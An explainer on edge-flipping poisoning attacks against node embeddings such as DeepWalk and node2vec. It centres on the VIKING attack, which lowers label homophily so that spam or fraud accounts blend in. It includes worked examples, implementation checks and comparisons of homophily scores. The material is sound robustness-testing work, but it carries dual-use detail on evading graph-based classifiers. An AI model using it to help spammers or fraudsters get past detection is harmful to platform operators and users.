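# Attacks on Node Embeddings That Edit Edges to Hide an Attribute

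## Node embeddings and what an attacker can edit

A node embedding is a short list of numbers, called a vector, that an algorithm computes for each node in a network so that related nodes get similar vectors. Other models take these vectors as input, for example to predict a missing label or recommend a contact.

The operator of a social network might check a few thousand accounts by hand, mark each one genuine or spam, and want to label the rest. If spam accounts mostly follow other spam accounts, and real people mostly follow people they know, an account's links indicate a good deal about which kind it is. The operator can then compute an embedding vector for each account from the links, train a classifier on the checked accounts and run it on the others. A spammer cannot edit the classifier or the hand-made labels, but can open accounts, follow people and unfollow them, which changes the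 network used to compute the vectors. If spam accounts end up with the same mix of neighbours as everybody else, the vectors may no longer separate the two groups.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* that fake followers are easy to create. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) give a similar example from shopping, where a fraudster edits the data so that fraudulent nodes pass as legitimate.

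### Graphs, tasks and scores

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A is a square table with one row and one column per node; the entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 if not. Most of the graphs here are undirected, so Aᵢⱼ = Aⱼᵢ and each edge sets two entries to 1. The degree dᵢ of node i is its number of edges, which is the sum of row i. An attribute is any property of a node, such as its class, community, gender, or degree. An edge flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one.

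Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes with the same attribute value. Friends tend to share interests, and linked web pages tend to cover similar topics. Heterophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes with different values.

Researchers test embeddings on two tasks. One is node classification, which predicts a node's label from its vector, usually with a simple model such as logistic regression. The usual score is micro F1, which pools the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) of all classes and computes 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). When every node has exactly one label and gets one prediction, micro F1 equals accuracy.

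Link prediction is the task of deciding whether an edge should join two nodes. The tester ranks node pairs by the similarity of their vectors and computes average precision. This means finding the share of true edges among the pairs ranked so far, each time a true edge appears, and averaging those shares. Two true edges at ranks 1 and 3 give (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The score of a random ranking depends on the proportion of true edges in the test set. Bojchevski and Günnemann use three non-edges for every edge, so a random ranking would score about 0.25, and a fall to that score would mean that the embedding had lost all information useful for the task.

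Three small datasets recur in this literature. Cora is a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven classes, with 7,981 links. CiteSeer is also a citation network, with 2,110 papers in six classes and 3,668 links. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 American political blogs, each either left-wing or right-wing, with 16,714 links.

Those are the versions that Bojchevski and Günnemann attack, with each edge counted once. The edge totals in their paper are twice as large, although their percentages use the single count. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, list other versions, with 2,708 nodes for Cora and 3,327 for CiteSeer. The denominator is worth checking before comparing two attacks. Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, give CiteSeer 7,388 edges, apparently a double count, and describe 1,000 flips as 18.74% of the network, whereas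 1,000 flips are about 27% of 3,668 edges.

### How the embedding methods use neighbours

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a technique for learning word vectors from text. The algorithm starts several random walks at every node, and each walk moves to a random neighbour at every step. It treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. Using a method called skip-gram, it slides a window along the walk and adjusts the middle node's vector to predict the other nodes in the window. Two nodes whose walks pass through the same parts of the graph get similar vectors, even if no edge joins them. The algorithm doesn't use labels, and a label can be predicted from the vectors only because, under homophily, walks tend to stay among nodes that share it.

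*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) changes how the walk chooses its next node. After a walk goes from node t to node v, the algorithm gives a weight of 1/p to returning to t, 1 to stepping to a neighbour of v that is also a neighbour of t, and 1/q to moving further from t. Setting p = q = 1 recovers DeepWalk.

The settings p and q affect which attributes the vectors encode. Grover and Leskovec embedded a network of the 77 characters in *Les Misérables*, with an edge between each pair that appears together, and clustered the vectors. With q = 0.5, the clusters matched groups of characters who share a sub-plot. With q = 2, the characters who bridge different sub-plots fell into one cluster, which reflects their role in the network more than which characters they appear with. A tester therefore has to hold p and q fixed when comparing a clean embedding with an attacked one.

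*LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) defines two kinds of closeness between nodes and does not use random walks. First-order proximity holds between linked nodes. LINE models the probability of a link as 1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ·uⱼ)), where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two nodes' vectors, so training pulls the vectors of linked nodes together. Second-order proximity holds between nodes that share neighbours. Each node gets an additional "context" vector, and training makes a node's own vector predict the context vectors of its neighbours. Tang and colleagues included second-order proximity because real data lack many true links. They train the two parts separately and concatenate the resulting vectors.

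A graph convolutional network (GCN) differs from all of these in that it starts from node features, such as the words of a paper, and trains on labels. The two-layer version of Kipf and Welling computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ).

X holds one row of features per node, W₀ and W₁ are weights learned in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into class probabilities. The graph's edges affect the output through Â, which is the adjacency matrix after adding an edge from each node to itself and dividing each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' new degrees. Multiplying by Â replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours', so with two layers, a node's output depends on nodes up to two steps away.

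Kipf and Welling were wary of the assumption that linked nodes share labels. Earlier methods added a penalty to the training loss to enforce it, and the GCN drops that penalty. But the GCN still sums over each node's neighbours, which helps most when neighbours resemble each other. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.56 for a two-layer network without the graph and 0.80 for a two-layer GCN. Using the edges therefore added roughly 24 points of accuracy in that test, and an attacker who can only edit edges has to target that contribution.

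DeepWalk and node2vec have no node features to rely on when edges change. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both as baselines alongside much newer graph models. Deleting half the edges at random lowered their accuracy by 9.6 and 9.8 points on average across four datasets, while many of the graph neural networks stayed comparatively stable. Random deletion is a much weaker test than an attack, because an attacker chooses which edges to change in order to do harm.

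### The matrix behind DeepWalk

DeepWalk looks awkward to analyse because it samples walks at random. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, showed that the sampling averages out. With long enough walks, DeepWalk amounts to factorising a fixed matrix that anyone can compute from A. In the form that attackers use, the matrix is log(max(M, 1)), with

M = vol(A)/(T·b) · (P + P² + … + P^T) · D⁻¹.

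- D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and D⁻¹ divides column j by dⱼ.
- P = D⁻¹A holds the probabilities of a single step: from node i the walk goes to each neighbour with probability 1/dᵢ. The entry (P^r)ᵢⱼ is then the probability of standing at j exactly r steps after standing at i.
- T is the window size, the largest number of steps at which two nodes still count as neighbours in the walk. In P^T it is an ordinary power and has nothing to do with transposing.
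- vol(A) is the sum of all entries of A, or twice the number of edges.
- b is the number of negative samples, random nodes that training sets against each genuine pair as examples of what not to predict.
- The logarithm and the maximum apply to each entry separately.

Earlier work on word vectors showed that skip-gram with negative sampling factorises the logarithm of a ratio, minus log b, where the ratio is how often two words occur together relative to how often they would by chance. On a graph, a long walk spends a fraction dᵢ/vol(A) of its time at node i, and r steps later it is at j with probability (P^r)ᵢⱼ, so the joint frequency is dᵢ/vol(A) · (P^r)ᵢⱼ. Dividing by the chance frequency, dᵢ/vol(A) · dⱼ/vol(A), leaves vol(A)·(P^r)ᵢⱼ/dⱼ. Averaging this over r from 1 to T and dividing by b gives M.

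The exact result is log M. But many pairs of nodes lie more than T steps apart, so their entries in M are 0 and have no logarithm. Qiu and colleagues therefore raised every entry below 1 to 1, which makes its logarithm 0. The embedding comes from a singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix, which splits it into ordered components. Keeping the K largest components and scaling each by the square root of its singular value gives every node a vector of K numbers. Bojchevski and Günnemann use T = 5, b = 5 and K = 64.

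When T = 1, this is the matrix that second-order LINE factorises. The entry for two linked nodes is vol(A)/(b·dᵢ·dⱼ). On Cora, with b = 5, the entry for two linked papers of degree 4 is 15,962/80, or about 200, and its logarithm is 5.3. For two linked papers of degree 50, the entry is 1.28 and its logarithm is 0.24. An edge between two low-degree nodes therefore has a much larger value in this matrix than an edge between two high-degree nodes, and once the product of the degrees passes about 3,190, the edge no longer shows up.

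A larger T spreads the effect of a flip over more node pairs. Adding an edge between i and j changes the degrees of both nodes and the step probabilities out of them. This changes the matrix entry for every pair of nodes that a walk of at most T steps can connect through i or j. The new edge also changes vol(A), which rescales the whole matrix slightly.

The theorem requires the graph to be undirected, connected and not bipartite (meaning that its nodes do not split into two groups with edges only between the groups), and the walks to be infinitely long. An attacker who cuts the graph into pieces breaks the requirement that it be connected. The theorem also assumes training with negative sampling, whereas Perozzi and colleagues originally trained DeepWalk with a different approximation, hierarchical softmax. It is therefore a good approximation of what people run, but not an exact description.

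### What the attacker knows, controls and may spend

A claim that an embedding withstands attack means little without a description of the attack. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that details such as the choice of target nodes can completely distort a comparison between attacks.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker edits the graph before training, so the model learns from the edited graph. In an evasion attack, the model is trained on the clean graph and applied to the edited graph only when it makes predictions. Evasion suits a GCN because an operator can apply its trained weights to a changed graph. DeepWalk's vectors belong to the nodes of one particular graph, and the operator has to compute or update them when that graph changes, so poisoning is the natural case for DeepWalk and its relatives. Either kind of attack can be targeted,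 aimed at chosen nodes, or untargeted, aimed at lowering performance across the graph.

A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. Ngo and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who sees the training data and labels but not the model, and "black-box" for one who has neither the parameters nor the labels. Other authors use these terms differently. Gupta and Chakraborty call their VIKING attack black-box because it ignores which embedding algorithm the victim runs, but its main version reads the label of every node, so Ngo and colleagues would call it grey-box. For someone testing a pipeline, the useful question is whether a real adversary could get the labels. Research topics in a citation network are public, while a social platform operator's list of known spammers is private.

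Most attacks in the literature assume that the attacker can flip any edge in the graph, but no spammer can do that. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, a 2026 paper on attacks that add new nodes, argues that editing existing parts of a graph requires permission and easily triggers alarms. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested a restriction that partly addresses this problem. They put 10%, 25% or 50% of Cora's nodes off limits and discarded every flip that touched one of them. With half the nodes off limits, only about a quarter of all node pairs could still be flipped, and the attack did less damage but remained somewhat effective.

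The budget is the number f of flips that the attacker may make. Each flip changes two entries of A, so the edited matrix differs from the original in 2f entries. Budgets are easier to compare across graphs as a share of undirected edges. For example, 250 flips are 3.1% of the edges in Cora and 6.8% in CiteSeer. A single total also lets an attacker concentrate every edit on one node, where a moderator might notice. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) therefore sets a limit for each node as well as a global one. Local limits can still be loose. In their targeted attack, Bojchevski and Günnemann allow d + 3 flips for a node of degree d. This limit is meant to keep degrees from changing noticeably, but in principle it lets the attacker cut all of the node's links and add three new ones.

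### Two nested optimisations

Bojchevski and Günnemann write poisoning as one optimisation inside another. Let A′ be the edited adjacency matrix, Z a table with one vector per node, and L the embedding method's loss, which is low when the vectors fit the graph well.

- Inner problem, the operator's: given A′, find the embedding Z* that makes L(A′, Z) as small as possible.
- Outer problem, the attacker's: among all symmetric A′ that differ from A in exactly 2f entries, find the one that makes L(A′, Z*) as large as possible.

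This version is designed to make the embedding worse in general. An attacker who wants to hide one attribute needs a different outer loss, because vectors can fit a graph poorly and still separate spam from genuine accounts. Gupta and Chakraborty therefore leave the outer loss unspecified, so the attacker can choose one that suits the task under attack.

Either way the problem is hard, first because edits are discrete. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change entries of A in small steps along a gradient, and a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. The attacker also cannot try every combination, because Cora has almost four million pairs of nodes and the number of ways to pick 250 of them has more than 1,100 digits.

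Each trial also takes a lot of computation because Z* depends on A′ and has to be retrained. To evaluate a set of flips accurately, the attacker must make them, recompute the embedding and measure the result. DeepWalk adds another obstacle because drawing random walks is not differentiable, so no gradient passes through that step.

Attackers avoid this by optimising a surrogate, a quantity that takes less compute than the inner problem. VIKING scores a flip using the labels of each node's neighbours, and trains no embedding while choosing flips. The spectral attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann estimates from the spectrum of the matrix M how much a flip would raise the loss. Neither surrogate is the attacker's actual objective, so the damage reported for both attacks is measured after retraining the embedding on the edited graph.

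## Choosing edits that mix a node's neighbours

VIKING starts from Gupta and Chakraborty's observation that an attribute with the same value on every node is useless in an embedding. If every account on a social platform had 200 followers, follower counts could not help a classifier find spam. An attacker who wants to hide an attribute would therefore like to make it uniform across the network.

Edge edits can make an attribute's values equal on all nodes only if the attribute is structural, meaning that it depends on the edges. For example, an attacker with a large enough budget could give every node degree 2 by rearranging the network into a ring. Edge edits can't change a class label, such as whether an account is spam or genuine. The attacker can only equalise the mix of neighbours, so that spam and genuine accounts have the same proportions of spam and genuine contacts. VIKING takes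 this approach to labels.

A graph of six nodes shows the difference. Nodes a1, a2 and a3 form a triangle of class A, nodes b1, b2 and b3 form a triangle of class B, and one edge joins a3 to b3. The graph has seven edges, and most nodes have neighbours only in their own class. Adding the five edges a1–b1, a1–b2, a2–b1, a2–b3 and a3–b2 gives every node two neighbours in A and two in B. The labels have not changed, but a2 and b2 now have the same four neighbours, so the edges no longer distinguish them. Five flips on seven edges is a far larger share than any realistic budget allows, and a real attack achieves only a partial mix.

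### From a graph to a ranked list of flips

VIKING takes the adjacency matrix A, the node labels and a budget of f flips. It then works as follows.

1. It collects candidate flips. For each node it sets one random edge aside, and every other edge is a candidate for removal. It also samples pairs of unlinked nodes as candidates for addition.
2. It puts the attribute into a feature matrix F with one row per node. For class labels, F has one column per class, and each row has a 1 in the column of the node's own class and 0 elsewhere. This is a one-hot encoding.
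3. It takes each candidate separately, flips it, computes a score θ for the edited graph, and gives the flip an importance of C − θ, where C is a constant.
4. It ranks the candidates by importance and makes the top f flips together.

The method for collecting candidates comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann's spectral attack. In their experiments, they sampled 20,000 unlinked pairs, about 0.5% of those in Cora. They reported that the sampling worked well in practice, though the attack never examines most of the possible additions.

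Setting aside one edge for each node guarantees that every node keeps at least one neighbour, but on a sparse graph this protects a large share of the edges. CiteSeer has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges. The rule protects 2,110 edges if each node has a different one set aside, and as few as 1,055 if pairs of nodes share them. This leaves between 42% and 71% of the edges as candidates for removal.

However, the rule does not keep the graph connected. In the six-node graph, the attack could remove the bridge and leave two separate triangles. Allowing an attack to split the graph affects the results somewhat. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) tested nine embedding methods in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* and found an average micro F1 of 0.651 after random attacks that kept the graph connected, and 0.612 after random attacks that could split it. This gap is small next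 to the variation among methods and networks, which had a standard deviation of about 0.16 in both cases.

The ranking takes little computation. One pass over the edges counts each node's same-label neighbours. Flipping the pair i, j changes only the neighbourhoods of i and j, so an implementation that stores these counts can update the score for each candidate in constant time and then sort the list. The spectral attack first needs the graph's eigenvectors, then sorts one value per node for every candidate. Bojchevski and Günnemann still report that calculating the eigenvalue changes takes only a few seconds on their datasets, so the difference in speed matters mainly on much larger graphs.

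### What θ computes

For a node v with degree d and s neighbours that share its label, the local homophily is h_v = s/d. With one-hot labels, θ is the Euclidean length of the vector that lists h_v for every node:

θ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²).

In matrix form, the calculation starts with the product PF, where P = D⁻¹A is the step matrix from DeepWalk. Row v of PF holds the share of v's neighbours in each class. For a3 in the six-node graph, with columns A and B, that row is (2/3, 1/3), and the matching row of F is (1, 0). Multiplying the two rows entry by entry gives (2/3, 0), which keeps only the share for a3's own class. Doing this for every node gives a table with at most one non-zero entry per row, and that entry is h_v. θ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

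Each node has to keep at least one edge because h_v, which divides by the node's degree, is undefined for an isolated node.

Gupta and Chakraborty's text describes the ratio of same-label neighbours to different-label neighbours, but their formula divides the number of same-label neighbours by the number of all neighbours. For a3, the ratio is 2 and the share is 2/3. For the four nodes away from the bridge, the ratio is 2/0, which is undefined, and the share is 1. Implementing the method from the text will therefore cause division by zero at nodes whose neighbours all have the same label as they do.

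Each kind of flip has a simple effect on h_v at either end of the edge.

| Flip at node v | New h_v | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neighbour with a different label | s/(d+1) | falls by s/(d(d+1)) |
| Remove a neighbour with the same label | (s−1)/(d−1) | falls by (d−s)/(d(d−1)) |
| Add a neighbour with the same label | (s+1)/(d+1) | rises by (d−s)/(d(d+1)) |
| Remove a neighbour with a different label | s/(d−1) | rises by s/(d(d−1)) |

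An attacker can lower θ in two ways, by joining nodes with different labels or by cutting edges between nodes with the same label. Cutting has no effect at a node whose neighbours all share its label, because d = s there and removing one of several matching neighbours leaves the share at 1.

The minimum of θ is 0, which occurs when no edge joins two nodes with the same label. This differs from an equal mix of labels, and a low θ does not necessarily mean that the label is hidden. In a university database where no edge joined nodes of the same type, Mara and colleagues found that more edges between different types made node2vec's vectors better for classification.

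### The six-node graph, flip by flip

In the six-node graph, the four nodes away from the bridge have h_v = 1, and a3 and b3 have h_v = 2/3, so θ = √(4 + 2 · 4/9) = √(44/9) = 2.211. The graph's 15 node pairs fall into five groups by symmetry. The table ignores the protected edges and sets C to the clean θ, so a flip's importance is how much it lowers the score.

| Flip | Equivalent pairs | Change in h_v | New θ | Importance |
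|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a1–b1 | 4 | a1 and b1: 1 to 2/3 | 1.944 | 0.267 |
| Add a1–b3 | 4 | a1: 1 to 2/3; b3: 2/3 to 1/2 | 2.034 | 0.177 |
| Remove a1–a3 | 4 | a3: 2/3 to 1/2 | 2.167 | 0.044 |
| Remove a1–a2 | 2 | none | 2.211 | 0 |
| Remove a3–b3, the bridge | 1 | a3 and b3: 2/3 to 1 | 2.449 | −0.238 |

The best addition lowers θ about six times as much as the best removal. Removing the edge a1–a3 changes the score only through a3, which already has a neighbour in the other class. The removal leaves a1 with one neighbour, a2, which is also in class A.

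Experiments with real embeddings are consistent with this at small budgets. When Mara and colleagues changed edges at random on CiteSeer, additions did more damage than deletions up to a budget of about 20% of the edges. At much larger budgets, deletions did more damage because a graph without most of its edges has little structure left to embed. θ does not capture this effect. If an attacker cut a homophilous graph down to one edge per node, θ would stay high as long as the remaining edges joined nodes with matching labels.

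### The constant and the sign

C is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which flips the attack chooses. Setting C = 0 changes the importances in the table to −1.944, −2.034, −2.167, −2.211 and −2.449, but keeps their order. Ranking flips by the fall in the sum of the squared h_v, without taking the square root, also gives the same order.

The choice of C does matter to an attacker deciding when to stop. If C is the clean θ, a flip's importance is positive when it lowers θ and negative when it raises it. VIKING makes the top f flips regardless of sign. If only 200 candidates lower θ and the budget f is 250, the last 50 flips leave θ unchanged or raise it.

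More seriously, the prose in Gupta and Chakraborty's paper describes choosing flips that lower θ, but equation 5 and Algorithm 1, as printed, favour flips that raise it. In the six-node graph, an attack that followed the printed version would first remove the bridge, the only edge between the two classes. The classes would then form separate components, making them easier to tell apart in an embedding.

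The prose very probably gives the intended direction. An attack that raises θ by adding edges would have to join nodes that share a label, which under homophily should help a classifier. Yet Gupta and Chakraborty report large drops in classification scores from additions alone. On PolBlogs, scores fall from 0.95 to between 0.81 and 0.83 for the DeepWalk and node2vec embeddings. Extra links between blogs on the same political side seem unlikely to cause such a drop. From here on, the importance of a flip means the amount by which it lowers θ.

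### The pull towards low-degree nodes

Joining two nodes with different labels reduces h_v² at both nodes, and the sum of squared h_v falls by the total of the two reductions. At a node of degree d, the reduction is h_v² · (2d+1)/(d+1)². If all of the node's existing neighbours share its label, h_v = 1 and the reduction depends only on degree.

| Degree of the node | Reduction in h_v² from one new neighbour with a different label |
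|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.174 |
| 50 | 0.039 |

Joining two such nodes of degree 1 reduces the sum by 1.5, about 19 times as much as joining two of degree 50. This is because each node counts equally in θ whatever its degree, and a single new edge is a larger part of a small neighbourhood. The effect is milder in the six-node graph, where adding a1–b1 has a higher importance than adding a1–b3, partly because b1 has two neighbours while b3 has three, and partly because the bridge has already lowered b3's local homophily.

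A preference for low degrees makes sense for DeepWalk, since an edge between two low-degree nodes also has a much larger value in the matrix that DeepWalk factorises. Experiments on graph neural networks give some support too. *Structack* (2021) sorted nodes into ten groups by degree, added 5% more edges between random nodes from each pair of groups, and trained a GCN on each result. The GCN was more accurate, and the attack therefore weaker, when the new edges joined high-degree nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) found a slight tendency towards low-degree nodes in an attack that follows gradients through the model's training and has no built-in rule about degree. Most of the edges this attack inserted joined nodes of different classes, and most of the edges it deleted joined nodes of the same class. These are the two kinds of edit that lower θ.

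Both papers also report a pattern in the distance between linked nodes, which θ cannot capture. In *Structack*, linking distant nodes did more damage than linking nearby ones, and the gradient attack tended slightly to join nodes that were further apart than average. θ depends only on direct neighbours, so two candidate pairs with the same degrees and the same local homophily get the same importance, even if the nodes are three steps apart in one pair and thirty in the other.

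Gupta and Chakraborty's check of the selected edges fits the formula less well. On Cora and CiteSeer they found nodes of low, medium and high degree among VIKING's flips, and concluded that degree does not characterise them. Under the formula, most of the nodes should have low degree, at least among the additions. Sampling the candidates and differences in h_v could make this pattern less clear. Their heatmap also divides the number of adversarial edges by the number of all edges at each degree, so it can show which degrees are present but not how many flips fall at each. A tester who reimplements the attack should plot the degrees of the chosen nodes and, if high-degree nodes dominate the additions, check the sign first.

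Knowing the labels may also help less than expected. In the tests by Mara and colleagues, adding random edges between nodes with different labels was among the most damaging attacks on classification on CiteSeer, but additions chosen by degree did about as much damage. One likely reason is that CiteSeer has six classes, so most random pairs have different labels anyway. A fair test of VIKING therefore compares it with both random cross-label additions and random flips, to see whether its ranking by degree and local homophily adds anything.

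### Flips that interfere with each other

VIKING computes each flip's importance on the clean graph and then makes all f flips at once. The importances are exact for single flips, but the combined effect of several flips is not the sum of their importances.

In the six-node graph, four additions tie for first place with an importance of 0.267: a1–b1, a1–b2, a2–b1 and a2–b2. With a budget of two, adding a1–b1 and a2–b2 brings every node to h_v = 2/3 and lowers θ to 1.633, a fall of 0.578. Adding a1–b1 and a1–b2 uses a1 twice and lowers θ only to 1.740, a fall of 0.471. The ranking doesn't distinguish between these pairs. If VIKING breaks the tie at random, it picks a pair with a shared node two times out of three.

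The problem is worse for nodes with a single neighbour. If that neighbour has the same label, the first new neighbour with a different label reduces the node's squared local homophily from 1 to 1/4, the second to 1/9 and the third to 1/16. These reductions are 0.750, 0.139 and 0.049, but the ranking scores each flip as 0.750. With 20,000 sampled pairs on Cora, each node appears in about 14 candidates on average, so the attack can easily use several flips on a node where only the first reduces homophily much.

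Interactions can also make a flip more useful than its importance on the clean graph suggests. Removing a1–a2, for example, has an importance of 0 there. Once a1–b1 exists, the same removal takes a1 from two matching neighbours out of three to one out of two, and θ falls by another 0.051. VIKING does not count this drop.

The obvious fix is to make one flip, update the importances and choose again. After the flip a1–b1, the importance of a2–b2 rises to 0.311 and that of a1–b2 falls to 0.204, so the attack would choose the better pair. The update takes little computation, because a flip changes the effect on the sum of squares only for candidates that share a node with it.

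The best flip at each step may not belong to the best set of f flips. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) identifies this problem in one of its own attacks, which at every step picks the link that most reduces the model's margin for the correct class. To address it, the paper proposes keeping a list of strong single links and a list of strong longer sequences, and building the next sequences from both. This relies on a finding from earlier work on network robustness that the strongest sequences usually contain strong shorter ones.

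*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) describes the same kind of interaction in two-layer graph neural networks, where the state of one edge changes the gradient for another edge that shares a node with it. But updating does not always help. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues while choosing flips and saw no benefit. Their result may not apply to VIKING, because their surrogate estimates the loss of the whole embedding, while VIKING's depends on two small neighbourhoods at a time. A tester can check whether updates help on a given graph by running VIKING with and without them at the same budget.

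### Attacking with a tenth of the labels

Gupta and Chakraborty also describe a semi-supervised version of VIKING, called VIKINGˢ, for an attacker who knows only 10% of the labels. The attacker computes DeepWalk vectors for the clean graph, uses the known labels to predict the other 90% from the vectors, and then runs VIKING on the known and predicted labels together. Gupta and Chakraborty report results comparable to those of the full version. The attacker still needs to see the whole graph, because both the vectors and the importances depend on it.

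Mara and colleagues found that classifiers trained on 10% of the nodes did clearly worse at predicting labels than those trained on half or more. The errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier using DeepWalk vectors will tend to mislabel a node surrounded by another class as a member of that class. The attacker would then overestimate the node's local homophily, and might use flips on a neighbourhood that was already mixed.

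Errors in the predicted labels matter more for additions when there are fewer classes. Suppose that 80% of the predicted labels are right, that the classes are equally large, and that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. With seven classes, about 94% of random pairs with different predicted labels really do have different labels. With two classes, only 68% do, because if exactly one of the two predictions is wrong, the nodes must share a class. Raising the accuracy to 95% brings the two-class figure to about 90%.

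Spam detection usually has two classes, so a spammer who relies on predicted labels would probably waste more flips than an attacker on a seven-class citation network. But spammers know the labels of the accounts they control, and those accounts' edges are also the easiest to change. A realistic test could give the attacker exactly those labels instead of a random 10%.

### Checking an implementation

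Gupta and Chakraborty published code for both versions, sample baselines and the three real datasets. Part of the code comes from Bojchevski and Günnemann's repository. They created their own repository on 14 February 2021 and, as of March 2025, had not changed it since that day. The code needs separately installed programs for node2vec and LINE.

The six-node graph is a quick test of this or any other implementation. With all 15 pairs as candidates and a budget of one, the attack should add an edge between a1 or a2 and b1 or b2. If it removes the bridge instead, the implementation has the sign reversed.

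The VikingAttack class in the Python library roksana differs from the VIKING method. Given a set of chosen nodes, it removes random edges that touch them, one edge per chosen node. It uses no labels, computes no θ and never adds an edge.

It can also exceed its budget. After picking the edges, the code deletes every edge between any two of their endpoints, including endpoints of different picked edges. If it picks a1–a3 and b1–b3 in the six-node graph, it also deletes the bridge a3–b3 but lists only the two picked edges as removed. A pipeline that survives this class has withstood random deletions around a few nodes, which is a much easier test than VIKING. A tester can verify the budget in any such test by counting the node pairs that differ between the adjacency matrices before and after the attack.

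## Checking what a label homogeneity score measures

VIKING lowers θ to hide a label, but lowering it too far can reveal the label. With two classes, a graph with θ = 0 reveals every label, because each node's label is the opposite of its neighbours'.

Three graphs on the same six nodes, with three nodes per class, make this concrete.

- **Bridged triangles.** This is the graph from the previous section, with a triangle for each class and one edge between them. θ = 2.211.
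- **Octahedron.** This is what the five added edges turn the triangles into. Every node has two neighbours in each class, so every h_v is 1/2 and θ = √(6 · 1/4) = 1.225.
- **Complete bipartite graph.** Every A node has an edge to every B node, and there are no other edges. Every h_v is 0, so θ = 0.

In the octahedron, each node has an edge to every other node except one, which belongs to the other class. The pairs without an edge are a1 and b3, a2 and b2, and a3 and b1. The two nodes of a pair have the same neighbours, so their rows in DeepWalk's matrix M are identical at every window size, and factorising M gives them the same vector. A classifier must give both the same label, so it gets exactly three of the six nodes right. In the complete bipartite graph, all A nodes share one set of neighbours and all B nodes share another, so the edges separate the classes perfectly.

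An attacker who kept lowering θ after reaching the octahedron would therefore make the label recoverable again. Nine more edge flips, removing the six same-label edges and adding the three missing cross-label ones, produce the complete bipartite graph.

Whether this helps the operator depends on whether the model is trained before or after the edges are edited. A rule that gives each node the majority label among its neighbours labels every node correctly in the bridged triangles and every node wrongly in the complete bipartite graph. In an evasion attack, the operator keeps using that rule, so θ = 0 is the best possible result for the attacker. In a poisoning attack, the operator can learn the opposite rule from the edited graph.

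### The same label under two window sizes

A label that the edges determine can still be missing from an embedding. For the complete bipartite graph, vol(A) = 18 and every degree is 3. A walk is in the other class after an odd number of steps and in its own class after an even number, with probability 1/3 for each node there. With b = 1 and T = 5, three of the five steps are odd, so M has entries of

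18/5 · 3 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 1.2 between the classes, and 18/5 · 2 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 0.8 within them.

DeepWalk's matrix raises the 0.8 to 1 before taking logarithms, so the entries become 0.18 between the classes and 0 within them, and the vectors separate the classes. With T = 2, one step is odd and one is even, so every entry of M equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and the matrix no longer distinguishes the classes. The same happens at every even T. At odd T, the entries of M are 1 + 1/T between the classes and 1 − 1/T within them, so the difference shrinks as the window grows.

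Setting b = 1 matters here because with b = 5, every entry would be below 1 even at T = 5. This graph is bipartite, and the theorem behind M excludes bipartite graphs. But every node has the same degree, so starting the same number of walks at each one produces the frequencies that M is based on.

### Six other scores on the same graphs

Most alternatives to θ use a table with an entry p(k, l) for each pair of classes k and l. Each edge counts once in each direction, and p(k, l) is the share of these directed edges that run from class k to class l. The row sum p̄ₖ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class k. The graph has n nodes in c classes, with nₖ nodes in class k.

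- **Edge homophily** is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label: h_edge = Σₖ p(k, k).
- **Node homophily** is the average local homophily: h_node = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n.
- **Class homophily** comes from Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*. It adds up how far each class exceeds its share of the nodes and ignores shortfalls: h_class = 1/(c−1) · Σₖ max(0, p(k, k)/p̄ₖ − nₖ/n).
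- **Adjusted homophily**, which network scientists call the assortativity coefficient, subtracts the edge homophily expected if edge ends were paired at random: h_adj = (h_edge − Σₖ p̄ₖ²)/(1 − Σₖ p̄ₖ²).
- **Unbiased homophily** comes from Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*. It compares the edges between each pair of classes with the edges inside them: h_unb = Σ (√(p(k, k)·p(l, l)) − p(k, l)) / Σ (√(p(k, k)·p(l, l)) + p(k, l)), where both sums run over pairs k < l.
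- **Label informativeness** (LI) measures how much a neighbour's label reduces uncertainty about a node's own label. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, define it as LI = Σ p(k, l) · log[p(k, l)/(p̄ₖ·p̄ₗ)] / (−Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ), where the upper sum runs over all k and l.

In the bridged triangles, six of the seven edges join equal labels. Uncertainty about a node's label falls from 1 bit to 0.592 bits once a neighbour's label is known, which gives LI = 0.408.

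| Score | Bridged triangles | Octahedron | Complete bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|
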